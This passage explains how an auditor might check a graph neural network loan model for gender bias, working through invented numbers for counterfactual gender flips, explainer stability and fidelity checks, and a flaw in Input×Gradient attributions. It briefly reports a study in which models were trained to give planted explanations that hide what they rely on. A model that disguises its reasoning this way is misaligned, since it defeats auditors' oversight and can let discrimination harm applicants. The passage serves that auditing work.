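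The bank may not need an explainer for this if there are only a few features. For an applicant with 27 features, a computer can quickly try each feature and all 351 pairs. An explainer becomes more useful when there are too many combinations to search.

### Auditing a loan model for discrimination

For an auditor, the most serious failure is an explanation that hides a bias, because she may then approve a discriminatory model. In 2026, Azzolin and colleagues tested how well developers could plant misleading explanations. They trained self-explainable GNNs with an extra penalty for explanations that differed from ones chosen in advance. On MUTAG, this reduced GSAT's accuracy only from 80.6% to 79.6%, and its explanations matched the chosen ones with an F1 score of 95%. The researchers also trained networks to give the explanations people expected while relying on other attributes. Their EST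 score would detect some of these explanations but not all.

The auditor therefore needs access to the model itself. Suppose she has it, along with the files of 600 men and 400 women who applied for loans. With invented numbers, her audit could go as follows:

1. She computes approval rates directly from the GNN's predictions. It approves 480 men (80%) and 240 women (60%), a gap of 20 percentage points with a margin of error of about six. This establishes that the outcomes differ, but not why. If the women have lower incomes, the auditor still has to decide whether that justifies the gap.
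2. She changes the recorded gender of one woman at a time and looks at the prediction before any explanation. Twenty of the 160 refused women would get the loan as men, and no approved woman would lose hers. The GNN's use of recorded gender therefore decided these 20 cases, whatever an explainer returns. They account for five points of the gap (20 out of 400). The other 15 points could come from features related to gender, from the women's neighbours, or from real differences in risk. If the bank used gender to decide which customers to link, the auditor also has to rebuild the links.
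3. She runs the explainer five times with different seeds for each of the 20 women. If it marks 10 of a woman's 40 links, two random selections would share 2.5 links on average. If its runs share eight, the explanation is repeatable, though it may still be wrong. If they share three, she shouldn't cite any particular link. A deterministic explainer always passes this step, so she should also try small corrections to the file.
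4. She compares each explanation with 100 random masks of the same size. If the marked links preserve the prediction better than 95 of the random masks do, they probably contain more of the information the GNN uses than most selections. If they beat only 55, she has no reason to prefer them, though this doesn't prove that the explainer failed.
5. She reports sufficiency and necessity with their settings. Suppose the probability of "bad risk" moves by one point when she deletes each unmarked link with 10% probability, by 12 points when she raises that to 50%, and by two points when she deletes three marked links. The explanation is then sufficient only under small changes and hardly necessary. These figures don't cover any change she hasn't tried.
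6. She checks whether the feature explanations mark gender for the 20 women in whose cases it was decisive. If they do so for only four, the absence of gender from other explanations is no evidence of fairness. If they do so for 19, the explainer can detect direct use of gender in cases like these, but it may still miss indirect bias.

The last step would expose a serious problem with Input×Gradient, the recommended default. Suppose the bank records men as 1 and women as 0. For every woman, the method multiplies the gradient for gender by zero, so gender gets a score of zero even if the GNN penalises women heavily. Integrated Gradients has the same problem if its baseline sets all features to zero. Reversing the codes would only move the problem to the men. Neither the benchmark nor AIM includes a fairness measure that would detect this.

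Explanations can still help the auditor investigate the 15 points that she couldn't attribute to recorded gender. If they keep marking occupation for refused women, she can replace those women's occupations with ones common among men who applied for similar loans, and run the GNN again. If the gap falls from 20 points to 12, she has evidence that the GNN's use of occupation contributes to it, even if the explanations behind the test were unreliable. If the gap stays the same, she can stop investigating occupation, but she hasn't ruled out the features and links that the explainer never marked.
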